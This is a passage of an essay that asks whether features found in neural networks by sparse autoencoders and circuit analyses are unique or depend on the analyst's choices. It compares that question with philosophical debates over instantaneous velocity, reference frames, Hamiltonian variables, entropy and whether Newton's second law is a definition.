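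The features an SAE finds can also change with its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find *canonical* features, meaning a unique and complete list whose members don't break down into smaller parts. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. To compare two sizes, they inserted features from the larger SAE into the smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse repeated information already there.

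Of the features in the 1,536-feature SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller SAE's list was incomplete. To test whether the features in a large list could be broken into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions from another SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 features and described each original direction with about four of them. It described the "Albert Einstein" direction as a mixture of features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

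This shows that the larger SAE's features overlap in meaning, but I don't think it shows that the model lacks an Einstein feature. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of "Einstein" may be missing from the mixture. And in Bushnaq's example, a circuit uses "bear" even though "bear" is entirely a mixture of attributes.

### The case for a unique list

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for one correct list of features. The paper assumes that such a list exists, with M directions, and that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of them. It also assumes that the directions are different enough that anyone who knew the list could recover their strengths. It then proves that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other equally exact list of this kind can use fewer features per input.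 A shorter list must use at least twice as many for some inputs.

"Varied enough" means that every combination of K features occurs, and that within each combination the strengths vary freely enough that they don't all fall on a few lines or planes. The colours and shapes don't meet this condition because every red square has the same strengths, (1, 1), so the theorem doesn't rule out the list of 100 combinations. If some squares were bright red and others pale red, one "red square" direction could no longer reproduce them all, and the separate features would have an advantage.

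Peng and colleagues also prove that an SAE too small to hold the whole list should still find the features most common in its training data, as long as the researcher chooses a suitable number of active features. Increasing the SAE's size should then add features without losing those already found.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had close matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. For PCA, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%.

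They also found that broad features can disappear and come back. A feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized SAEs, which had separate features for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", but recovered in the largest ones. Accuracy did not dip when the medium-sized SAEs could use as many features at once as the largest. This may explain part of the conflict with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs used around 40 features at a time at every size, while the largest SAEs in the newer study used 128.

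*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a similar mathematical approach, giving conditions under which two trained SAEs must nearly agree on the directions and strengths of their features. One condition is that both SAEs reconstruct the activations with little error.

These results make it hard to argue that SAE features are arbitrary, since 70% of them survived a 32-fold increase in the size of the SAE. But a match at 46 degrees is a loose standard for calling two features the same, and 30% of the features failed even that. The theorem also concerns the best way to describe activations, without reference to later layers. A feature could be stable because the training texts have a stable structure, as with the "Stark" feature in a network with random weights. Stability is therefore good evidence that a feature isn't a product of the analyst's method, but it doesn't show whether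 the feature belongs to the data or to the model.

### Many algorithms for one network

Describing a model's whole computation might settle which features it uses, even if describing its activations can't. For very small networks, researchers can check every possible description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

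XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues searched the network for parts that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They could label the neurons in each part as logical steps in an average of 536 ways. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping values had exactly the effect it would have in the algorithm. They found such places for both algorithms, 159 in total.

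A neuron that adds two inputs, A and B, shows where some of this freedom comes from. If each input is either 0 or 1, the neuron's value is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who has to label each value as true or false can draw the line between 0 and 1, which makes the neuron "A or B", or between 1 and 2, which makes it "A and B". Both labels fit, but I think this neuron has a definite role, which is to count how many inputs are 1, and the ambiguity comes from insisting on a true-or-false label.

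Finer labels probably wouldn't remove all the alternative explanations, and larger networks had many more of them. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several functions at once, up to about four, which suggests that training on more functions leaves fewer alternative explanations. They couldn't run the full search on a large network, but they found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

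*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result about this kind of test. To check whether a network follows some algorithm, a researcher chooses a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces one variable's value with its value from another input, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the network's output changes the way the algorithm's would. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the test's definition also permits non-linear ones.

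Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that gives the right outputs will pass the test. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation in each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes the algorithm's output after the swap, and selects an activation that makes the network give that output.

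They also trained such maps in practice. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a complicated enough map, Pythia models with random weights passed nearly every test, even on examples the map hadn't been trained on. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the success must have come from the map.

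This weakens the intervention test as evidence that a model uses a variable. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map will work on new inputs, but in experiments researchers found maps that did, at least on similar sentences. Linear maps are much less permissive. They came close to a perfect score only in the trained model, and simpler maps were enough as training went on. Another reason to prefer linear maps is that each layer starts by multiplying and adding. But networks can also decode information over several layers, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Any claim that a model uses a variable therefore assumes something about how the model can read it.

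### Taking the weights apart

One way to rely less on assumptions about reading is to look at what does the reading, which is the weights. Bushnaq suggested this as a remedy for the animals problem, and researchers have since developed several methods. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a layer's weights as a set of simple components. Component c reads the activation x along a direction v_c and writes the result along a direction u_c, so the layer's output is approximately

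g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + … + g_C(v_C · x)u_C

The number g_c is zero when component c doesn't matter for the current input.

This avoids the double counting in the bear example. One component can read the bear direction and another the size direction from the same activation. The components' outputs have to add up, but the directions they read don't have to add up to the activation.

The weights alone don't determine how to divide a model into components. For example, a layer that passes on two numbers, x and y, unchanged is the sum of a component that copies x and a component that copies y. It is also the sum of two components that copy the parts of the activation along any other two directions at right angles, such as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). A method therefore needs a further rule for choosing components.

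*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for pieces of the weights that have similar effects on the rest of the network. It starts with small pieces, partly to save memory, and someone then has to group them into complete mechanisms. I think this is a better starting point than activations alone, because the criterion refers to what the network does. But a researcher still chooses how many components to allow and when to count two pieces as one mechanism.

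### Three accounts of one layer

Researchers have worked out one layer in detail in the small network that does modular addition, or clock arithmetic, but their explanation changed twice along the way. The network represents the numbers a and b as waves, cos(ka), sin(ka), cos(kb) and sin(kb), where k sets the frequency. To add the numbers it needs

cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb)

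which involves multiplying waves together. But the layer in question consists of ReLU neurons, which can't multiply their inputs together.

In the original 2023 analysis, the researchers ran every possible input through the layer and found that its output was close to what multiplication would give. They didn't explain how the neurons computed it.

Lawrence Chan, who had worked on that analysis, later suggested a mechanism. The product of two numbers is a difference of squares:

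xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product of 3 and 5 can be written as (3 + 5)²/4 − (3 − 5)²/4, which is 64/4 − 4/4 = 15. ReLU neurons can approximate a square with a series of straight lines, as in the ten-neuron layer that computes x², so the multiplication layer might be calculating two squares and subtracting one from the other.

The third explanation, in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), is that the neurons together approximate an integral. In a simplified version, each neuron has its own phase φ and computes ReLU(cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ)). For each possible answer c, the network multiplies the neuron's value by cos(kc + 2φ) and adds up the results. If there are many neurons and their phases are evenly spread around the circle, the sum is proportional to

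∫ ReLU(cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c))

where the integral runs over a full circle. The last factor is largest when c equals a + b on the clock, which is the right answer. No neuron multiplies two waves, and no group of neurons computes a square. The desired wave appears only when the network adds the neurons together.

Researchers described this tiny network in three different ways, but only two of the descriptions conflict. The first describes what the layer computes, and it is still true. The other two describe how the layer computes it, and they imply different weights. Computing squares would require neurons arranged to build up two curves, whereas the integral requires phases spread around a circle and output weights that turn at twice the rate. *Modular addition without black-boxes* supports the integral with a formal proof as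 well as experiments. Researchers could decide between the two mechanisms because they could inspect every neuron, which is far harder in a large language model.

### Different descriptions for different purposes

Chan is more relaxed about cases like this and thinks people can use "feature" for anything from a single memorised example to a true step in the network's algorithm, as long as they make clear which they mean. Suppose a model sorts pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes, and a researcher has 20 pictures. The researcher can describe the model with two features (colour and shape), four (one for each kind of object) or 20 (one for each picture).

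The longer lists are also useful. Software testers often divide the possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, and test each group. If a model treats all blue eggs alike, a researcher can check its behaviour on blue eggs as a group without knowing whether the model has a separate feature for blue. Models also memorise some facts one by one, such as celebrities' birthdays, so a feature for a single fact may be the right description.

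Chan accepts that the choice of description depends on its purpose, but does not treat features as only convenient. Chan points out that a description built from the wrong features will probably go wrong on new kinds of input, which researchers can test.

Suppose a researcher trains a model on every combination of ten colours and ten shapes except purple hexagons. If the model handles colour and shape separately, it should recognise a purple hexagon the first time it sees one. If it has a separate detector for each combination, it has none for purple hexagons and will probably fail. On the other 99 combinations, the two accounts can make identical predictions, and the researcher can use whichever is easier. To find out which account describes the model, the researcher can test it on a purple hexagon.

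Joshi and colleagues describe this situation as an *equivalence class*, a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A new test can shrink the class by ruling out some of the explanations.

Sometimes no test can decide between two descriptions. When two SAEs describe the same plane with different axes, the later layers may give no reason to prefer either pair. The researcher can then choose whichever is more convenient, as with coordinates in physics. The plane, and how the output changes as the activation moves within it, are the same with either pair.

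## Velocity as a property of bodies and as a term in a description

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it is for a body to have a velocity (its speed together with its direction). The number physicists assign to it also depends on the choice of reference frame, much as a point's coordinates depend on the choice of axes. Yet researchers who find a direction in a network that represents a ball's speed usually take for granted that the speed itself is a plain fact about the world, which anyone with a radar gun can check.

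### A limit of averages

A body's average velocity over an interval is the change in its position divided by the time taken:

average velocity = [x(t + Δt) − x(t)] / Δt

Suppose someone drops a stone near the Earth's surface, and after t seconds its position is about x(t) = 5t² metres below where it started. Between one second and two seconds it falls from 5 metres to 20, an average of 15 metres per second. Between 1 and 1.1 seconds the average is 10.5, and between 1 and 1.01 seconds it is 10.05. Over an interval of Δt seconds starting at one second, the average is 10 + 5Δt. As Δt shrinks, the average gets as close to 10 as we like, but it never equals 10 because Δt can't be zero.

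The velocity at exactly one second is the *limit* of these averages, 10 metres per second. A number L is the limit if, for every tolerance ε, there is a length δ such that every interval shorter than δ has an average within ε of L. For the stone, δ = ε/5 is short enough. Intervals that end at one second have averages of 10 − 5Δt, which have the same limit.

In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), the philosopher Bertrand Russell concluded that velocity is nothing more than this number. On this view, which philosophers now call the *at-at theory*, motion is only being at different places at different times. A body is at rest at a given moment if it stays in one place throughout some interval around that moment. Russell rejected the idea that a moving body is also in a "state of motion" at each instant. He also held that acceleration is a number and not a physical fact, so a force, as the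 supposed cause of acceleration, would cause something that never happens.

The at-at theory has an answer to Zeno's argument against motion. He argued that an arrow doesn't change its location at any instant, so it doesn't move at any time, so motion is impossible (Arntzenius 2000, *Are There Really Instantaneous Velocities?*). Russell could accept the premise without accepting the conclusion, because on the at-at theory a flying arrow and one hanging from a thread may be exactly alike at noon and differ only in where they are shortly before and after.

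### Whether a state at an instant can include velocity

Physicists need velocity to predict what happens next. Suppose two stones of equal mass are level with a window at noon. One is falling past at 10 metres per second, and someone has just let go of the other. Gravity pulls equally on both, but a second later the first is 15 metres below the window and the second is 5 metres below it. If a stone's state at noon, together with the laws of motion, fixes where it goes, then that state must include something that differs between the two stones.

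Arntzenius and David Albert argued that velocity in Russell's sense can't do this. Their argument, which Butterfield (2005), in *Against Pointillisme about Mechanics*, summarises, runs roughly as follows:

1. In Russell's sense, a body has a velocity at noon only if its average velocities over shorter and shorter intervals around noon approach a limit.
2. Having a velocity at noon therefore implies something about other times. The body has to exist just before and just after noon, and its positions then can't jump about wildly.
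3. A body's state at one instant should not, by logic and definition alone, imply anything about its state at other instants. Only laws of nature should connect them.
4. So velocity isn't part of the body's state at noon.
5. Without velocity, the state at noon and the laws don't fix what happens next.

If this is right, classical mechanics, the standard example of a deterministic theory, isn't deterministic in the usual sense. Calosi and Fano (2014), in *Arrows, balls and the metaphysics*, describe the threat as physical theories turning out to be *non-Markovian*, meaning that the future depends on more than the present state.

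The disputed step is the ban on implications for other times. The philosopher Sheldon Smith replied that a velocity at noon is compatible with any position at any other single moment. A stone falling at 10 metres per second at noon could be a kilometre away a millionth of a second later, since classical mechanics has no speed limit. The velocity only rules out certain patterns of positions, such as jumps that continue however close to noon one looks. Smith added that physicists have never adopted the ban and count velocity as part of the state.

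Butterfield thinks both sides are partly right. Velocity is *extrinsic*, because it has implications beyond the body at that moment. But it is also *local*, because the body's positions in an arbitrarily short interval are enough to fix it. Whether a local quantity counts as part of an "instantaneous state" is then mostly a question about words, and Butterfield would follow the physicists in counting it. This answers the worry about determinism, but it means that the state at noon contains a little information about the moments around noon. Meyer, in *Infinitesimal Action*, describes a view that draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. On this "process theory", velocity is a coarse-grained description of where a body is during a short stretch of time, not an instantaneous quantity.

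In *How Can Instantaneous Velocity Fulfill Its Causal Role?*, Lange (2005) raises an objection to Russell's account of velocity that rewording can't remove. A baseball's velocity as it leaves the pitcher's hand helps cause its later path. For Russell, this velocity is a relation among the ball's positions just before and just after release. But a relation can be a cause only if the things it relates are causes too. For example, when a balance tips to the left because the object on the left is heavier, both objects affect the balance. So the ball's positions just after release would have to help cause its path after release, which includes those same positions.

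A defender of Russell can choose shorter intervals. The ball's positions within a hundredth of a second of the release can explain where it is a tenth of a second after the release, so that no position helps to cause itself. Lange replies that velocity should be a single cause of *all* the later positions, and no one interval is short enough for all of them.

Defining velocity from earlier positions alone would solve this problem but create another for acceleration. A charged body's position in an electric field affects the force on it, and so its acceleration at that moment. If that acceleration were only a relation among the body's present and past positions, the force would have to affect those positions, which it can't do.

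Lange's objection matters only to people who think mechanics describes causes. Russell dismissed causation as "a relic of a bygone age", and nobody needs the concept to calculate where a baseball will go.

### Velocity as a further property

Some philosophers avoid these problems by treating velocity as a property in its own right, like mass or electric charge. Michael Tooley proposed this in *In Defense of the Existence of States of Motion* (1988), defining velocity by its role in the laws of motion. It is whatever property v a body has at each instant that makes these formulas true:

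x(t₂) = x(t₁) + ∫ v(t) dt

v(t₂) = v(t₁) + ∫ F(t)/m dt

Both integrals run from t₁ to t₂, F is the force on the body, and m is its mass. Russell defines velocity as the rate of change of position, whereas Tooley takes velocity as basic and gets positions by integrating it over time. On Tooley's account, a body has v at an instant regardless of where it is at other instants, so v can be part of the body's state and can cause its later positions.

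In ordinary cases, the two kinds of velocity have the same value. Butterfield points out that the formula for position doesn't guarantee this, because raising v from 10 to 50 at a single instant leaves the integral unchanged. But the formula for force rules out such a spike. As long as forces are finite, v changes continuously and equals Russell's limit at every instant.

Tooley therefore had to rely on unusual cases. In one, a particle's position at each moment is random, and by luck it follows a smooth path for a while. The particle has a velocity in Russell's sense, but Tooley thinks it has no real velocity, because nothing about it at one moment influences where it will be later. Butterfield has the opposite intuition, and adds that Tooley's formulas don't settle who is right.

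Another case is a perfectly rigid billiard ball that hits an identical ball at rest. The moving ball instantly stops and the other moves off at the same speed. Each ball's average velocity just before contact differs from its average just after, so at the moment of contact neither ball has a velocity in Russell's sense, and their kinetic energy is undefined too. Tooley thinks each ball could still have a definite velocity at that moment, although their paths don't determine which ball is the moving one. Lange objects that such a fact would make no difference to anything else, and physicists are suspicious of such quantities. He also argues that the case is impossible in classical mechanics if every change of velocity has a cause, because an instantaneous collision would need an infinite force. Real collisions take time, and the balls' velocities change smoothly.

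If Lange is right about this, the extra property makes no difference to the prediction of any motion that classical mechanics allows. Arntzenius objected that the property is redundant, because the theory adds it and then adds a law that sets it equal to an existing rate of change. Lange is more worried that it makes velocity mysterious. People may know only what electric charge does and not what it is in itself, but it would be odd to say the same of moving at 5 centimetres per second. If velocity were only contingently connected to a body's path, it could have swapped roles with magnetism, which Lange finds bizarre.

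Lange prefers to think of velocity as something like a tendency. If a body is moving at 5 centimetres per second at noon, that means it is true at noon that the body's path will start off at that speed if the body continues to exist. A body that disappears at noon can still have a velocity at noon, just as a glass that never breaks can still be fragile. Because this velocity doesn't consist of the body's later positions, it can cause them without circularity.

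It is hard to say, on this view, what makes the "if" statement true. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, but Lange denies that velocity has any such basis. Two bodies could then be alike in every other way at noon and differ only in what they would do next. Lange answers that laws of nature also involve facts about what *would* happen, so explanations in physics depend on such facts anyway. Harrington (2011), in *Instants and Instantaneous Velocity*, accepts that Lange avoids the problems Arntzenius found in earlier theories of this kind, but thinks the tendency view is perplexing in its own way. Harrington defends a version of the view that time has no instants.

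Better measurements seem unlikely to settle this dispute. *On Classical Motion* (McCoy, 2018) reverses Russell's theory by taking velocities as basic and deriving positions from them. Physicists can use either theory to predict where a stone will land, and McCoy argues that the evidence supports both equally well.

### The ball on the train

A body's velocity has a value only relative to a *frame of reference*, the standpoint from which someone measures positions, though most of this debate treats it as a single value. Suppose a train moves along a straight track at 30 metres per second, and a passenger throws a 1 kg ball forward at 20 metres per second relative to the train. Air resistance and a curtain then slow the ball by 5 metres per second over half a second.

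| | Measured from the train | Measured from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the ball when thrown | 20 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Velocity of a seat on the train | 0 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Difference between ball and seat | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Kinetic energy of the ball when thrown | 200 J | 1,250 J |
| Acceleration as the ball slows | −10 m/s² | −10 m/s² |

Positions in the two frames differ by the distance the train has travelled, 30t metres. Velocities therefore always differ by 30 metres per second. This constant cancels when one velocity is subtracted from another, so both frames agree on velocity differences and on acceleration. Kinetic energy depends on the square of velocity:

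½m(v + u)² = ½mv² + muv + ½mu²

With m = 1, v = 20 and u = 30, this is 200 + 600 + 450 = 1,250 joules.

The ball has 200 joules in the train's frame and 1,250 in the ground's, but the damage it can do is the same in both. Suppose another 1 kg ball, thrown at the same speed, hits the front wall of the carriage without slowing on the way and stops there. In the train's frame it loses all of its 200 joules, which heat and dent the ball and the wall. In the ground's frame it slows from 50 to 30 metres per second and loses 1,250 − 450 = 800 joules. Of these, 600 go into the train's motion, because the ball pushes the train forward, and the other 200 heat and dent the ball and the wall, as before.

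So the ball has no single velocity, but its velocity relative to any given object is a matter of fact. Someone on the platform can work out that the ball is moving at 20 metres per second relative to the train, and the passenger can work out that it is moving at 50 metres per second relative to the ground. Both are right, because each velocity is a relation between the ball and something else. Distance works the same way, since a town's distance is always its distance from somewhere else, such as Paris.

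This is a problem for anyone who, like Tooley, thinks that a body has its velocity on its own. Butterfield stresses that the problem predates Einstein, because classical mechanics already works equally well in any frame that moves steadily. One could reply that one frame is truly at rest and that a body's true velocity is its velocity in that frame. The train example doesn't refute this, but no experiment in classical mechanics could be used to identify the frame. Lange, who assumes such a frame for simplicity, cites absolute velocity as a quantity that makes no difference to anything else, and says this led Einstein to relativity.

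Acceleration is a better candidate than velocity for something that a body has by itself, but only frames that move steadily relative to each other agree on it. If the train brakes, a ball on a frictionless floor accelerates forward relative to the train although nothing pushes it. Physicists can recognise frames like this because bodies in them accelerate without a force. In relativity, ordinary acceleration also varies between steadily moving frames, but the length of its four-dimensional counterpart does not.

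The frame also matters when researchers probe a network for speed. If one camera films the throw from inside the train and another from the platform, a direction that tracks speed relative to the camera should give 20 for one clip and 50 for the other. A researcher who labels both clips "20" would wrongly conclude that the direction had stopped tracking speed.

### Momentum in place of velocity

Physicists can also describe the same motion without including velocity in the state. In *Hamiltonian mechanics*, a nineteenth-century reformulation of Newton's mechanics, the state consists of a position q and a momentum p. The total energy, as a function of q and p, is the *Hamiltonian* H. For a ball moving straight up or down, it is

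H = p²/(2m) + mgq

and the equations of motion are

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q = −mg

Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball upwards at 20 metres per second, and take g as 10. In the Hamiltonian version, the ball starts with height q = 0 and momentum p = 20. Its momentum falls by 10 every second, so after one second p = 10 and q = 15. Newton's laws give the same height, and a velocity of 10. Velocity appears in the Hamiltonian version only as the rate at which q changes, and one of the equations of motion makes it equal to p/m.

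Lange argues that this only moves the problem of instants to the rate at which momentum changes. The problem seems solved at first because any position can go with any momentum, and a law instead of a definition now connects momentum to the path. But the force on a body at an instant causes its momentum to change at that instant, and this rate of change helps to cause its later momentum. If the rate is just a limit of momenta at different times, some of those later momenta again have to help cause themselves.

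Lange also warns that Hamiltonian mechanics allows so much freedom in choosing variables that its equations need not follow causes. For instance, one can define a new "position" Q = p and a new "momentum" P = −q. The Hamiltonian becomes Q²/(2m) − mgP, and the usual equations give

dQ/dt = ∂H/∂P = −mg

dP/dt = −∂H/∂Q = −Q/m

These equations describe exactly the same flight of the ball, but its momentum now plays the role of position. If we could tell from the equations alone which quantities were fundamental, we would reach two different answers for the same ball.

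With a network, however, researchers can test which of two equivalent quantities it uses. As with speed and distance in the ball network, they need examples in which the two don't vary together. If later layers use a direction that has the same value for a 2 kg ball at 10 metres per second and a 1 kg ball at 20, the network computes with something like momentum. This would show which variable the network uses, but not that momentum is more real than velocity.

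### Four questions about a feature

The debates about velocity involve at least four separate questions, which one can ask about any quantity that a researcher proposes as a feature.

- *Does its value depend on an arbitrary choice?* Velocity depends on the frame of reference, and so do momentum and kinetic energy. Velocity differences don't.
- *Is it derived from other quantities?* Russell derives velocity from positions. In Hamiltonian mechanics, it comes from momentum and mass. For Tooley, it is basic.
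- *Could prediction do without it?* Momentum can replace velocity, and so can positions at two nearby moments. But position at a single moment isn't enough, as the two stones at the window show.
- *Does it exist at an instant?* Tooley and Lange think a body has its velocity at an instant. In Russell's sense, a body has a velocity at an instant only because of where it is around that instant.

A quantity may be real even if it is derived, depends on an arbitrary choice, or isn't needed for prediction. Density is just mass divided by volume, but a rock still sinks because it is denser than water. The ball's speed depends on which reference frame we choose, but its speed relative to the train describes a real relation between the two. If prediction is possible without a quantity, that shows only that people or networks have alternatives.

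The answers affect what researchers should look for. A network that receives one sharp video frame at a time can't determine velocity from a single frame, so it has to combine information from several frames or use other clues. If a value depends on the frame of reference, the researcher has to say which reference frame the labels use.

### A direction that tracks entropy

Lawrence Chan listed reasons why a neuron might be *polysemantic*, meaning that it seems to respond to several unrelated things. Lucius Bushnaq suggested adding that the model might be using a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. Bushnaq imagined a researcher who knows little about thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks a gas's entropy, a less familiar quantity than velocity. The direction's value rises when the gas gets warmer, but sometimes also when two different gases mix, so the researcher decides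 that it must be polysemantic.

Entropy measures how many arrangements of the molecules are consistent with the large-scale state of the gas. It equals k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose a box contains half a mole of argon on one side of a partition and half a mole of neon on the other, both at 300 kelvin and the same pressure. Heating the box to 476 kelvin with the partition in place raises the entropy by about 5.8 joules per kelvin. Removing the partition while the gases stay at 300 kelvin raises it by the same amount, because each gas spreads into twice the volume. Someone who thought the direction measured temperature would therefore infer that mixing had warmed the gases by 176 kelvin, although their temperature had not changed.

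Chan replied that this case seemed to belong with one already on the list, in which a computation mixes several natural concepts. Chan said that people derive entropy to model the environment better, rather than observing it there. But Chan agreed that the more important point was that the researcher might not understand the concept.

Chan is right that entropy is derived, since physicists calculate it from quantities such as heat and temperature, but this doesn't make it a feature of the model rather than the world. Velocity is also derived on Russell's view, yet the network that predicts where a ball will land could still be tracking it. Once someone specifies which large-scale properties count, the state of the gas determines its entropy whether or not any network computes it.

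That specification involves a choice. Suppose the box contained two forms of argon that differ only in atomic mass. A physicist who treats them as different gases will calculate that entropy increases when they mix, and one who ignores the difference will calculate no increase. Both can make correct predictions about experiments that don't depend on the difference. An entropy direction in a network might therefore depend on which differences between gases the network's inputs show.

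A gas's behavior could also be predicted without entropy. In principle, someone could calculate it from the position and momentum of every molecule. More practically, a network could store the gas's temperature, volume and composition, which together fix its entropy, without ever computing the entropy from them. If researchers found that later layers used an entropy direction, they would have learned something about this network's algorithm that they could not have worked out from the physics alone.

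Counting the possible arrangements of a gas at an instant doesn't require information about the gas at other times. But an arrangement includes how fast each molecule is moving, so anyone who thinks velocity can't be part of an instantaneous state has the same problem with entropy.

Bushnaq's researcher could test whether the direction has one meaning or several. If it tracks entropy, heating the box to 476 kelvin should raise its value by as much as removing the partition does. If it only lumps warmth together with mixing, the two increases need not be equal. The researcher could also fill both halves of the box with the same kind of argon, so that removing the partition doesn't change the entropy. If the value still rises, the direction is tracking something else.

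## Newton's laws as facts about nature and as compressions of events

Physicists use velocity, momentum and entropy mainly because laws connect them to other quantities, so it matters whether the laws describe the world. Newton's second law, F = ma, is the standard example. It equates the force F on a body with its mass m times its acceleration a, so a force of 10 newtons makes a 2 kg ball speed up by 5 metres per second every second. Engineers rely on the law to design bridges, yet people still disagree about whether Newton discovered a fact about forces or only defined the word "force". *Newton's Second Law* (2026) follows the dispute from Immanuel Kant in 1786 to the present.

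### F = ma as a definition

Testing F = ma requires measuring force, mass and acceleration separately. Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), argued that nobody can do this for force. A physicist might hang the same weight from two bodies in turn and, if it holds each of them still, conclude that the upward forces on them are equal. But a weight is slightly heavier at the pole than at the equator, so it may have changed when moved from one body to the other. Using a spring instead has a similar problem, because its stiffness varies with temperature. The physicist also has to assume Newton's third law, which here means that the weight and the body pull on each other equally hard. Nobody can check this without already having a way to compare forces.

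Poincaré concluded that the only remaining definition of force was that of the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff, who defined it as mass times acceleration. Mass was also hard to define. When two bodies act only on each other, the ratio of their accelerations gives the ratio of their masses, but everything else in the universe acts on them too. Poincaré ended by defining masses as "co-efficients which it is found convenient to introduce into calculations", which he called a confession of failure.

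Poincaré also showed how physicists could protect the law from any experiment. In Newtonian mechanics, a body's acceleration depends only on the positions and velocities of bodies. Suppose someone discovers a particle that breaks this rule by obeying

d⁴x/dt⁴ = −kx

A defender of Newton can define a new quantity y = d²x/dt² and rewrite the equation as two:

d²x/dt² = y and d²y/dt² = −kx

In suitable units, y looks like the position of an invisible second particle. The acceleration of each particle now depends only on where the other one is, so the law still holds.

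The philosopher Brian Ellis took a similar view in 1965. According to *On the independence problem of Newton's first law* (2025), he held that force is a convention that follows from the decision to treat steady motion in a straight line as natural. If people had treated free fall as natural instead, as Einstein later did, they would not have needed a force of gravity. *Foundations of Newtonian Dynamics* (2012) still recommends the definitional reading to students.

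### The factual part of F = ma

If force is defined as mass times acceleration, the definition fits any motion. If a ball zigzags around an empty room, we can multiply its mass by its acceleration at each moment and call the results forces. The list of forces will be as long as the list of accelerations, and it won't help predict the next zigzag. The physicist Richard Feynman made this point with an invented quantity called "gorce", discussed in *Section 12–1 What is a force?* (2018). If gorce is defined as the rate at which a body's position changes, then nothing moves unless a gorce acts on it, which is true but useless. *Basic Force Laws* quotes Feynman's conclusion that forces must have "some independent properties, in addition to the law F = ma".

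One such property is that the forces and masses have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a physicist uses a spring to push pairs of carts apart on a smooth track. When carts A and B separate, B accelerates twice as fast as A, so A has twice the mass of B. When B and C separate, C accelerates three times as fast as B, so B has three times the mass of C. Then A has six times the mass of C, and C should accelerate six times as fast as A when those two separate. If C accelerated only five times as fast, no set of masses would fit all three measurements.

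With ten carts there are 45 pairs, and the physicist can measure a ratio for each. Once one cart's mass is set as the unit, only nine masses are left to choose, so 36 of the 45 ratios are predictions that could have failed. The computer scientist Peter Shor argued more generally, in a comment on the forum question *Are Newton's "laws" of motion laws or definitions of force and mass?*, that under some possible laws of physics no consistent assignment of masses and forces would exist. He added that Newton's laws imply that an astronaut floating in space can't get moving without throwing something, and asked whether a definition could imply anything like that.

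Nielsen (2019) says that most of the content of F = ma is in the left-hand side. The equation is useful only because a fairly simple rule gives the force on a body from the positions, velocities and charges of the matter around it, and the same rule works everywhere. Nielsen also asks why force determines acceleration and not velocity. If the law were F = mv, the surrounding matter would determine how fast a ball moves, and nobody could choose how hard to throw it. ComPADRE's *On the definition of force* adds that physicists keep the law because a few kinds of force cover nearly all motion of everyday objects, and that they would drop it if every sliding block needed its own kind of force.

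It may even be possible to measure the two sides separately after all. Stefanini and Reali (2015), in *Newton's second law*, imagine laboratories that each contain a spring balance. Inside a laboratory, the balance gives the weight per kilogram, γ, of whatever hangs from it. In a freely falling laboratory γ is zero. An observer in free fall can then track another laboratory by radar and measure its acceleration A without using any springs. The factual claim is that

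γ = −KA

with the same constant K for every laboratory. The minus sign is there because things in a laboratory that accelerates upwards weigh downwards. People normally choose the unit of force so that K is 1, which hides the fact that the equation connects two different measurements.

Poincaré had already considered such experiments with stretched threads, and replied that they could equally be described as tests of the threads. The experiments also can't be done on the Earth and the Sun, because nobody can attach a thread to them. Stefanini and Reali avoid this problem by accounting for gravity in their choice of freely falling laboratories instead of counting it as a force.

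F = ma can't fail on its own, because someone can always invent another force. But the package of F = ma, fixed masses and a few simple force laws can fail, and it would if a physicist had to add an invisible particle for every pair of carts. Poincaré mostly agreed. He described the laws as "Conventions, yes; arbitrary, no", because experiments had led people to adopt them. If this is right, the factual part of the law is largely a fact about economy, namely that nine numbers are enough to give 45.

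### Accurate but false

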